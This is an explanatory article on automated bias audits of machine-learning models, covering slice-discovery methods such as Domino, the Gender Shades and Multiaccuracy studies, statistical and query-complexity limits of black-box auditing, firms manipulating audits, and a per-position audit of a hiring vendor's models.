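# Automated bias auditing: using AI to find a model's systematic errors and trace them to its training data

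## What an automated bias audit does

In an automated bias audit, an algorithm or AI model (the auditor) probes another model (the target model), finds kinds of input on which the target errs or decides differently, and looks for the cause in the target's training data. Target models range from classifiers that read X-rays to language models that rank job applications. "Bias" here means a systematic shift in a model's decisions or error rate tied to an attribute of the input, such as an applicant's sex or the make of an X-ray machine.

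AI audits in general cover much more than automated bias audits do. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, uses a textbook definition of an audit as a systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to a system, and lists methods from code review to studies of users' experience. Scheffler (2026), in *Opening AI's black box*, quotes Danaé Metaxa, a co-author of the textbook, on a narrower version, in which auditors probe a system methodically, measure its outputs, and infer from them how it works. This version is well suited to automation. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it with testing a firm's human recruiters, which would require assembling everyone involved in hiring and giving them stacks of applications to judge, whereas a program can query a model repeatedly at little cost.

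An automated bias audit has three steps. The auditor proposes an attribute that may affect the target model's behaviour, tests whether it does, and looks for the cause in the training data. For example, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) describes how models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have relied on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. To find this fault, an auditor would first have to propose "no chest drain" as an attribute to test. It would then compare the share of collapsed lungs that the model misses in images with and without a drain. Finally, it would count the drains in the training images and find that most images of collapsed lungs also showed a drain.

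The proposal can come from a person's list, from an algorithm that groups the target model's recorded mistakes, or from a language model's guess at what the misread images have in common. To test it, the auditor can compare results across existing inputs, or change only that attribute in one input and see whether the output changes. Comparing existing inputs is easier, but something else may vary with the attribute. For example, the patients without drains may also have been scanned on an older machine. In the last step, an imbalance in the training data suggests a cause but doesn't establish it, because many datasets are imbalanced in ways that do no harm.

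### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose that a classifier labels 1,000 test images, 950 from group A and 50 from group B, with these results:

| | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 950 | 38 | 4% |
| Group B | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The supplier can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy for a model that makes errors six times as often on group B, because group B hardly affects overall accuracy. That figure would be 96.2% if the model got all 50 group B images right and 91.2% if it got them all wrong.

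Twelve errors is a small number, so the auditor needs to check whether chance could explain them. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that the model errs equally often on both groups, and rejects it only if the results would be very unlikely if it were true. If the true error rate were 5%, group B's 50 images would produce two or three errors on average, and twelve or more in only about one of every 200,000 such tests. The gap is therefore real, but its size is uncertain because the data are consistent with a true error rate for group B anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Testing many attributes also creates false alarms. At the customary 5% threshold, an auditor that tests 1,000 attributes unrelated to the model's errors will wrongly flag about 50 of them.

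A slice is a set of inputs that share a describable attribute, such as group B or "X-rays without a chest drain". When poor performance on a slice is masked by a good average, medical researchers call it "hidden stratification". According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, the differences in performance can exceed 20%, and the remedy is to score a model separately on each subset that matters. That requires a record of the patient's characteristics, the scanner and so on for every test image. These records often don't exist, so researchers have built slice discovery algorithms, which search a model's results for weak slices without needing group labels.

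### Measuring a shift, and judging it

The gap in the table is a difference in error rates, but an audit can express bias in other ways. For a group *g*, let *Y* be the right answer for an input and *Ŷ* the target model's answer, with 1 standing for the positive answer ("invite to interview", "diseased"). The main group measures are:

- selection rate, P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *g*): the share of the group that receives the positive answer;
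- error rate, P(*Ŷ* ≠ *Y* | *g*): the share of the group that the model gets wrong;
- false-negative rate, P(*Ŷ* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *g*): among members of the group whose right answer is positive, the share that the model misses.

Selection rate is the only one of these measures that an auditor can compute without knowing the right answers. This makes it the usual measure in hiring, where employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains that the US "four-fifths rule" flags ratios below 80%. In medicine, the false-negative rate tends to matter more. If 10 people in a group of 50 have a disease and the model misses 6 of them without raising any false alarms, its error rate is only 12%, but its false-negative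 rate is 60%.

The measures can give conflicting results even when they are calculated correctly. If half of group A and a quarter of group B qualify, a model that makes no mistakes has an error rate of zero for both groups. But it selects B at half the rate of A, so B's impact ratio is 50%, far below the four-fifths threshold. Whoever commissions an audit has to decide which measure fits its purpose, and a finding of "no bias" means little to readers who don't know which measure was used.

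A measured shift is not necessarily unfair. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes that the test under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. A lifting test, for example, will select fewer women than men. An employer might defend it for furniture removers but hardly for accountants, even if the selection rates were identical. An auditor can supply the rates, but judging whether the test is fair also requires knowledge of the job. Some biases are dangerous even though they raise no question of discrimination. A model that misses tumours on images from one brand of scanner, for instance, harms patients.

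### How training data produces a failing slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed failures that other researchers had reported and picked out three common causes, all of them in the data.

A model may fail on a slice because the slice is rare in its training data. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error over all the examples, and a rare kind of case adds little to that total, so the model may never learn to handle it. In a set of pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, for instance, few of the hip fractures were cervical (breaks through the neck of the thigh bone), and models trained on the set did worse on them. Eyuboglu and colleagues built rare slices for their experiments by making a subclass between 1% and 10% of its class.

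An attribute may also be correlated with the label. In the standard example, training images that showed a chest drain usually showed a collapsed lung, so a model could score well by detecting drains. Researchers call an attribute a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. A model that relies on the drain misses collapsed lungs without one and raises false alarms on healthy lungs with one. The misses are more serious because patients without a drain have not been treated yet. Counting groups would not necessarily expose the problem, since a dataset could hold equal numbers of images with and without drains and still contain hardly any untreated collapsed lungs. "Data imbalance" therefore covers unequal combinations of attribute and label as well as unequal groups.

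Labels may also be wrong more often in one slice than elsewhere. The survey's example is a model for spotting malformed aortic valves, whose training labels came from short rule-based programs. A rule can miss one whole kind of case, and a model trained on its labels may then miss it too. Human annotators can produce the same effect, for example when people from one country label another country's street signs. These errors are hard for an auditor to detect because the test set was often labelled in the same way, so a model that has learned the mistakes is scored as correct.

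All three causes produce a high error rate on some slice, but they need different fixes: more examples of the rare case, examples that break the correlation, or new labels. Some slices are hard for reasons that counting examples would not reveal. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined a model that sorts patches of mammograms into normal and abnormal. The model missed more abnormalities where the image showed architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue, even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Race was not significantly associated with missed abnormalities, so an auditor that checked only demographic groups would not have found the problem with architectural distortion.

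### What the auditor can reach

How far an audit gets through the three steps depends on the auditor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the activity inside the network, and train the model further. Grey-box access lies between the two. The paper puts training data, documentation and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead counts training data as part of white-box access, so an auditor with "white-box access" may or may not be able to see what the model learned from.

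In a bias audit, outputs alone are enough to propose attributes and test them, but a black-box auditor can only conjecture about causes in the data. Internals can help show what a model responds to, such as whether some part of the network reacts to chest drains, but they do not include a list of the training images. Training data alone is not enough either, because, as Cen and Alur point out, the same data can yield many different models, depending on the architecture, settings and learning algorithm. They conclude that black-box access to the finished model is the minimum for a meaningful audit, since only the finished model shows what will happen in use. Black-box access can be the minimum and still be insufficient, as the title of Casper and colleagues' paper states. The third step, establishing a cause in the data, needs both the data and the model, and preferably a way to estimate how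 the model would change if certain examples were left out, which is what training data attribution does.

Few auditors have all that. In the scheme of *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, the company that owns the model typically has full access. A business that deploys somebody else's model has its own logs and prompts, and an outside regulator typically has inputs and outputs. So the model's owner is usually the party best able to find the cause of a bias and the one with the most to lose by publishing it.

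### Gender Shades, an audit by hand

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, carried out by hand the kind of audit that automation tries to extend. They tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. The existing test collections were of little use for the purpose, since 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. The researchers therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Three annotators labelled the portraits by sex and skin type, and a dermatologist settled the skin types. The error rates were as follows:

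| | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The gap persisted when Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent in quality and the members of parliament varied in skin type. They ran this check because poorer photographs from some of the African parliaments might have explained the gap. All of Microsoft's errors on the South African portraits were on darker-skinned women.

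*Gender Shades* could not take the third step, because none of the companies disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that facial shapes or styles of presentation common among darker-skinned women were scarce in that data. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. Eyuboglu and colleagues later listed the case as a rare slice, as though the cause were known, but the unbalanced datasets that *Gender Shades* measured were public test sets, not the vendors' training data.

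The method is also hard to extend to more attributes. Two attributes with two values each make four groups, but ten make 1,024, so 1,270 portraits would leave about one face in each group. People also cannot label an attribute they have not thought of.

### Who orders audits now

Academics still run audits on their own initiative, including one that Stanford HAI described in May 2026, which covered 4 million job applications. Governments have begun to require audits or regulate auditors. California enacted two laws in September 2026. Starting in 2029, one of them will allow only registered auditors to conduct audits needed for compliance with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Connecticut chose to require notices to applicants and employees instead of audits, although its courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI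 in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

New York City has gone further for hiring and promotion. Employers there must obtain an independent bias audit of any automated decision tool every year and publish a summary. Enforcement has been weak. Cunningham and Witt describe a December 2025 review in which the State Comptroller looked at the same sample of companies as the city's inspectors and found substantially more potential violations. According to Cen and Alur, the city's rules call for selection rates, scores and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The rules do not require auditors to examine the training data, so an audit can stop after the second step and still comply.

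## What can be proved about auditing by queries

The number of cases that a black-box auditor can test limits how small a bias it can detect. Suppose a model errs on 10% of one group's cases and 15% of another's. To detect that gap, the auditor needs about *n* cases from each group, where

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 holds the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size (its "power"). The answer is about 680 cases per group. A gap half as wide, 10% against 12.5%, needs about 2,500.

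Rare groups require larger random samples. If a group makes up 1% of inputs, a random sample must contain about 68,000 inputs to include 680 of its members. Where records show who belongs to the group, the auditor can sample members directly and avoid most of the extra sampling.

Searching for weak slices also multiplies the number of tests. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a slice can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each one, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 slices, counting the whole population as one. At the 5% threshold, testing them all on an unbiased model would produce about 2,950 false alarms on average. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Audits of language models with paired inputs use corrections of this kind. Here the correction raises the requirement from 680 cases per group to about 2,900, only about four times as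 many as for a single test. The rarity of some slices increases the amount of data needed far more. If the attributes are independent and evenly split, a slice that fixes all ten contains one input in 1,024, so collecting 2,900 cases from it would take about three million inputs.

### Searching for groups is a learning problem

An auditor that checks only a few broad groups can miss a bias completely. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but rejects every Black woman. New York City's rules would catch this case because they require rates for combinations of sex and race, but they would miss the same pattern in attributes they leave out.

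An auditor cannot consider every conceivable group either, because any imperfect model is "unfair" to the set of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a class of groups in advance, such as all combinations of the recorded attributes. They note that for *d* yes-or-no attributes, the data needed to estimate the rates of 2^*d* groups to within *ε* grow only as *d*/*ε*². The obstacle is computation, since a computer can quickly check 59,049 slices but not the roughly 12 billion billion that 40 attributes define.

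They proved that searching such a class is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a known problem in which a learner receives labelled examples and a class of simple rules. "Agnostic" means that no rule is guaranteed to fit the labels well. "Weak" means that the learner only has to beat a coin flip by some margin. If some rule in the class has an error rate of at most 1/2 − *ε*, the learner must, with high probability and in a reasonable time, find one with an error rate of at most 1/2 − *ε*′, where *ε*′ is positive but may be smaller than *ε*.

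An auditor can treat the target model's decisions as labels and try to predict them from group attributes alone. Suppose the model accepts half of all applicants but 70% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. It then accepts 45% of everyone else. A rule that predicts "accepted" for members of the group and "rejected" for the rest is right 58% of the time. If the model accepted exactly half of every group in the class, no rule in the class could do better than 50%. A rule that beats chance therefore identifies a group that the model treats differently.

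Auditing is hard in the worst case because weak agnostic learning is. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, for some populations no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find the mistreated group, even when the groups are just combinations of yes-or-no attributes. But ordinary learning methods, such as logistic regression and boosting, often work well on real data. The equivalence holds for each population separately, so a learner that succeeds on a dataset will also work as an auditor on it. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search groups defined by weighted sums of 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime.

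If such an auditor finds a mistreated group, anyone can easily confirm the finding by computing the group's rates on new data. A failure to find one is harder to interpret, because the learner may have been too weak to detect a group that exists.

The theorem assumes independent samples from the population, recorded group attributes and a model that accepts half of all cases, but hiring tools accept far fewer. If a tool accepts 5% of applicants, a rule that always guesses "rejected" is right 95% of the time, and knowing about a mistreated group may not improve that accuracy. The paper's practical algorithm handles this by penalizing different wrong guesses differently. The paper measures unfairness by multiplying a group's share of the population by the gap between its rate and the overall rate, so a 30-point gap for 1% of people (0.003) scores lower than a one-point gap for half of them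 (0.005).

### An auditor that predicts the target's errors

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, built an auditor for cases in which no one has recorded the groups. It needs black-box access and a fairly small set of labelled examples. For each example *x*, the right answer *y* is 0 or 1, the target model outputs a probability *f*(*x*), and the difference *f*(*x*) − *y* is the residual. If a classifier gives a woman's photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a man, the residual is 0.9. The procedure is as follows:

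1. Compute the residuals on the labelled examples.
2. Train a simple model *h* to predict the residual from the input. Kim and colleagues used ridge regression for images and a small decision tree for census records.
3. Average *h*(*x*) × (*f*(*x*) − *y*) over new examples. If the target's errors are pure noise, the result will be close to zero.
4. If the average exceeds a tolerance *α*, the target is systematically wrong on inputs where *h* is large. Shift its predictions on those inputs in the opposite direction.
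5. Repeat with the shifted predictions until the average is no more than *α*.

In each round, the auditor also searches the inputs that the target originally classified as positive separately from those it classified as negative, because false alarms and misses may have different causes.

A model is "multiaccurate" if this average stays within *α* for every function in a chosen class, not just for one *h*. Its predicted probabilities are then about right on average for every large enough group that the class can describe. The model can still make many errors within a group, because residuals cancel if it overrates half of the group and underrates the other half. Kim and colleagues proved that a group's error rate is at most 2(*α* + *τ*)/*γ*, where *γ* is the group's share of the population and *τ* measures how far the best function in the class departs from the right answers within the group.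 Guaranteeing an error rate below 10% for a group that makes up 1% of the population requires an *α* of 0.0005 or less. The paper's bound on the number of labelled examples grows at least as fast as 1/*α*², which is 4 million when *α* is 0.0005.

In practice the method needed far fewer. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to label faces as male or female, using more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. They then audited it with the parliamentary portraits from *Gender Shades*, giving 855 to the auditor and keeping 415 for testing. The auditor had no labels for skin type. The table shows error rates on the test portraits. For comparison, it includes the results when the researchers used full access to the classifier to retrain its last two layers on the same 855 portraits.

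| | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 9.9% | 39.8% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| After black-box correction | 3.9% | 12.5% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| After retraining | 2.2% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The auditor's scores also gave some clues about what was wrong. In the first round, the highest-scoring images showed women of both skin types and the lowest-scoring showed men in suits, which suggests that the classifier associated suits with men. In the second round, the highest-scoring images all showed darker-skinned women. The evidence is a handful of pictures, and no one tested the suit hypothesis by changing the clothes.

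On a second collection of faces, 79% of them men, the correction lowered the error rate for women from 23.1% to 11.3% but raised the rate for men from 0.7% to 3.2%. The paper's "do-no-harm" theorem allows this increase, since it only limits a group's new error rate to three times the old one plus a margin.

The auditor can find only groups that its features can express, a limit that also applies to slice discovery in images. It did best with a compressed description of each face from a separate network. That network had learned to reconstruct faces, so its descriptions kept details such as skin colour. After correction, the error rate for darker-skinned women was 12.5% with these descriptions and 17.0% with features from the classifier's own second-to-last layer. The proofs also assume correct labels and a fresh sample in every round. With only a few hundred labelled examples, an auditor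 has to reuse them, and after enough rounds it starts to fit noise.

### When the company can change the model

In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur say that one strength of black-box audits is that their results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is true only if the company keeps using the model it showed the auditor.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, studied an auditor that queries a model to estimate the difference between two groups' selection rates. With random sampling, the number of queries needed grows as 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the error the auditor will tolerate. Estimating the difference to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes up to about 770 queries per group, and estimating it to within one point takes up to about 19,200.

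Suppose that 10,000 women apply, the auditor queries the model on 1,000 of them, and the model selects 500. The auditor's estimate of a 50% selection rate is a good one. After the audit, however, the company could switch to a model that gives the same answers for those 1,000 women, so repeating the queries would not reveal the change. The new model could reject all the other women, for an overall selection rate of 5%, or select them all, for a rate of 95%.

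Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within *ε* of the truth for every model the company could switch to without contradicting an audited answer. Such an audit can require far more queries than plain estimation. In one of their examples, a fixed number of random queries gives a rough estimate however large the population, while a manipulation-proof audit has to query a constant fraction of the population.

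The auditor's main defence is to know what type of model the company uses. If the model must be a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, a few well-chosen queries near the threshold rule out most alternatives. The best deterministic auditor keeps track of every model of the declared type that fits the answers so far. It chooses the query that minimises the number of further queries needed in the worst case, and stops when the selection-rate gaps of all the remaining models lie within 2*ε* of one another. Yan and Zhang proved that no deterministic auditor can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries in the worst case. They also proved that even approximating the number of queries it needs is computationally intractable, so they designed a randomised version that needs more queries by logarithmic factors but can run on standard learning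 algorithms.

Knowing the type of model can greatly reduce the number of queries needed, even when the company is honest. For linear classifiers with *d* features, and groups with normally distributed features, the number is about the smaller of *d* and 1/*ε*², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 features and an error of one percentage point, an auditor needs about 20 queries instead of 10,000. More flexible models can remove this advantage. The VC dimension of a type of model is the size of the largest set of inputs that such models can label in every possible way. When it exceeds 1/*ε*², no auditor can do much better than random sampling for some populations.

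These results assume that the auditor knows the type of model and the distribution of inputs, and that any replacement model is of the same type. A company that updates a neural network every few weeks, or calls another firm's model through an interface, may not meet any of these conditions. In *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024) object to the first assumption. They also point out a danger in measuring a copy of the target model instead of the model itself. If the copy disagrees with the target on 2% of inputs and the smaller group makes up 5% of the population, the measured gap could be wrong by up to 40 percentage points, because all the disagreements might fall in that group.

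Their own auditor does not need to know the type of model. It treats the target as a weighted sum of simple patterns in the features and uses queries to estimate the largest weights. For group fairness, it still needs on the order of 1/*ε*² samples, as random sampling does. Their proof of resistance to manipulation covers changes to half of the weights, so it does not cover a company that can switch to any model consistent with the audit.

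### Which models are hardest to audit

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that against a company with that much freedom no auditor can beat random sampling. If the company's type of model can produce any pattern of answers, the range of selection-rate gaps that remain possible after the audit is

2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried).

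The gap can run from −1 to +1, so the full range is 2. After an audit of 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8, and narrowing it to 0.1 would require querying 95% of each group. The formula doesn't depend on which queries the auditor chooses or what the answers are, so choosing queries cleverly doesn't narrow the range any further. The same holds for an auditor that doesn't know the type of model, because it cannot rule out any pattern of answers.

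Real models are less flexible than that, so Godinot and colleagues measured how much room for manipulation four families of models leave: linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They tried 500 settings across the four families on three datasets, auditing a random 10% of the data each time. On the two larger datasets, with 6,172 and 22,268 people, linear models and perceptrons left very little room under any setting. Trees and boosted trees could leave much more, and on the largest dataset some settings came close to the full range of 2. The difference was smaller on the smallest dataset, which had 395 students, because even simple models could fit most patterns in so few records.

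On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted best were usually easy to audit, so an honest company would tend to choose an auditable model anyway. But in most cases, a dishonest company could switch to the hardest-to-audit setting in the same family and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates that a company can produce and an auditor can check.

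The experiments covered models for tabular data, not large image or language models. Godinot and colleagues argue that the problem extends to large models, because many of them can fit almost any training labels and still predict well on other data. A company could train such a model to give acceptable answers on the audited cases and pursue other goals on the rest, so it would not need to lie during the audit.

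The framework still assumes that if the company replaces its model, the new model will repeat every audited answer. A company that can recognise an auditor's queries could answer them with a separate, compliant model, and the auditor could not then discover how the company treats the public, whatever queries it chose.

### Asking for comparisons instead of answers

Companies also have reason to limit queries, because anyone who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) proposes an audit that reveals less. The auditor submits one person from each group, and the company returns only the differences between the model's decisions. With two groups, the response is +1 if the model selects only the first person, −1 if it selects only the second, and 0 if it selects both or neither.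 The average response equals the difference in selection rates between the groups, however the auditor pairs people up.

A "bias probe" is a rule, learned from the model's responses, that predicts how the model will treat a new pair. The auditor asks only about pairs on which the remaining candidate rules disagree. The auditor can also break the results down by another feature, such as income, to show at which levels the model favours one group. Ajarra and Basu caution that such a breakdown does not show that income causes the difference.

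The number of queries needed depends on two measures of how flexible the class of comparison rules is. One is the Daniely–Shwartz dimension *D*, a relative of the VC dimension, and the other is a new "multi-star number" *s*, the size of the largest set of queries such that, for each query in the set, the class contains a rule that differs from some reference rule on that query alone. If *ε* is now the share of pairs that the learned rule may get wrong, the auditor needs at most about the smaller of *s* and *D*/*ε* queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. To guarantee success, any auditor needs at least about *D* queries, and at least about the smaller of *s* and 1/*ε*. When *s* is small, greater precision requires few extra queries. But these bounds hold only if the class is known and contains the true comparison rule, and for a very flexible model both *D* and *s* may be too large for the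 bounds to be useful.

The protection against copying is also partial. Ajarra and Basu proved that finding a small set of comparison queries that would identify the model among a list of candidates is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. This makes it hard to plan how to copy the model with the fewest queries, but it doesn't stop someone from sending many. They measure leakage in bits, so an audit that narrows 1,000 candidate models to 20 has leaked log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits. A response of +1 or −1 also reveals both decisions in the pair. If the auditor could choose its pairs freely, it could then match a person whose result it knew with each member of the other group and learn all their results. The protocol prevents this by fixing in advance how pairs are drawn, so the company has to enforce that rule.

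Ajarra and Basu also consider a company that falsifies some responses. If the chance of falsification stays below one half for every query, regardless of earlier queries and responses, the auditor can replace each query with several similar pairs and take the most common response. But if 30% of responses are wrong, either from falsification or because the substitute pairs differ, an audit of 1,000 queries needs about 130 responses per original query to keep the added risk of failure near 5%. The limit of one half is also hard to justify for a company that controls the interface and can falsify every response.

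### Explanations, and what queries cannot settle

A company could instead provide more information with each answer. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies audits that test whether changing one feature alone, such as an applicant's postcode, ever changes the model's decision. Without explanations, an auditor can try random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If 1% of such pairs receive different decisions, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

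For a linear classifier, one query is enough to tell whether a feature affects the decision, provided the company returns a counterfactual explanation, the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision. The difference between the original input and the counterfactual is parallel to the model's weights, so the feature matters exactly when its value differs between the two. For decision trees, where the explanation is the input's path through the tree, the worst-case number of queries grows with the number of nodes. Both results assume that the company is truthful, which is a strong assumption when the explanation could incriminate it.

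Yadav and colleagues also define which properties an auditor can test by queries. A property is testable if it is always the same for any two models that give the same answer to every input. Selection rates on a given population and sensitivity to a feature are both testable. A developer's intentions are untestable, and Cen and Alur list them among the things black-box audits cannot reveal. The cause of a bias in the training data is also untestable, since two companies could train on different data and arrive at models that give the same answer to every input.

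## Searching a model's errors for groups it fails

An auditor with a record of a model's past decisions can search that record for badly served groups without querying the model. The results depend on how finely the auditor divides the cases. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by models from one vendor, pymetrics. The models pass the four-fifths rule when all applications are pooled, but many fail it in individual jobs.

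Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 people who already do the job from random people in its database by how they play. The classifier scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. Positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, so the researchers assume employers rarely consider anyone the model does not recommend.

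US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues computed impact ratios for every position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as failing for a group if the group's impact ratio was below 80% and the gap was statistically significant.

| | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions that fail | Positions that fail after correction |
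|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

In the pooled data, the selection rate for Black applicants is 90% of the rate for white applicants, well above the threshold. The last column uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions at or below 5%. (The Bonferroni correction is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false alarm.) After correction, 82 positions still fail for Black applicants, and on average no more than about four of those should be false alarms.

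Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the discrepancy in an interview with Smith (2026), published as *Q&A*. She imagined a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. If the model selects 60% of the group for warehouse jobs and 40% for finance jobs, and does the reverse for everyone else, both groups can have an overall selection rate of 50%, even though the impact ratio within each job is only 67%. The real failures also varied by role. After correction, 16.7% of the computing and mathematical positions failed for Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of the sales positions.

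The failing positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants. The vendor's published audits pooled results across positions. New York City's guidance appears to take the same approach when a vendor supplies data from several employers, so a vendor could comply with the city's rules without detecting these failures.

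Like most hiring audits, the study measured selection rates, not errors. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, so the study probably missed some failing positions. It also has no evidence about causes. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She adds that the models learn from each firm's existing staff, who may not be very diverse.

Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, more than would be expected if the models' decisions were independent. These people may share some way of playing the games, but the data has no column for it, so an audit by race and position cannot pick them out. Auditors of image and text models routinely face the same problem.

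### Domino: grouping the mistakes and naming the groups

Domino, the slice discovery algorithm that Eyuboglu and colleagues built, needs only a set of labelled examples and the target model's outputs on them. Suppose that a classifier has learned to detect birds from photographs in which birds usually appear against the sky, and now reports birds in empty skies. Domino would look for this fault in three steps:

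1. **Embed.** A separate model, such as CLIP, turns each photograph into a list of numbers, its embedding. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, so it places a photograph of an empty sky close to the words "empty sky".
2. **Slice.** A clustering algorithm groups photographs that have similar embeddings, the same right answer and the same answer from the target model. Empty skies that the classifier mistook for birds should form one group.
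3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, which leaves whatever is distinctive about the group. It then picks the closest match from a list of thousands of phrases.

The second step uses a mixture model, which treats the data as if each example came from one of several hidden slices. For example *i*, let *z*ᵢ be the embedding, *y*ᵢ the right answer and *ŷ*ᵢ the target model's answer. Domino chooses the slices *S*ⱼ that maximise

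Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*S*ⱼ) × P(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) × P(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)^*γ* × P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)^*γ*

Here P(*S*ⱼ) is the share of examples in slice *j*, and the other terms measure how well the example fits that slice. The embeddings in each slice follow a multidimensional bell curve. The number *γ* sets how much weight the search gives to the model's mistakes relative to the photographs' appearance. With *γ* at zero, Domino would group photographs by appearance alone. A large *γ* produces slices in which the model makes the same kind of mistake almost every time, even if the photographs have less in common.

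To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues needed models whose weak slices they already knew. They made 1,235 test settings from photographs of faces and objects, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each setting they gave the data one of the three faults described earlier: a rare subclass, a misleading correlation or a concentration of wrong labels. They kept a trained model only if its accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower on the affected slice. They also simulated models whose other errors were random, so there would probably be no second weak slice to confuse the scoring.

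Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. According to the paper's summary, it produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings. The researchers scored names only on natural images. There, Domino ranked the right name or a synonym first in 41.0% of the settings with a misleading correlation, 39.0% of those with wrong labels and 34.7% of those with a rare subclass. The right name was among the top ten phrases about half the time. These are useful leads for a person to check, but Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the known faults, so its results cannot show that a model has none. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give a false sense of security.

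For correlation slices in natural images, Domino's clustering did worse than a much simpler method that groups examples by their correct label and the model's prediction, so that all the misses form one group and all the false alarms another. This makes sense if one shortcut causes most of the errors. When a model detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will have no drain, so clustering them further adds little.

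The embedding also limits what the auditor can find. In tests with trained models on natural images, Domino scored nearly 15 points higher with CLIP than with the target model's own internal activity. The difference was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a model that relies on an attribute has to represent it somewhere. But CLIP learned from captions on the web, and Eyuboglu and colleagues say its biases may make some underrepresented groups harder to discover.

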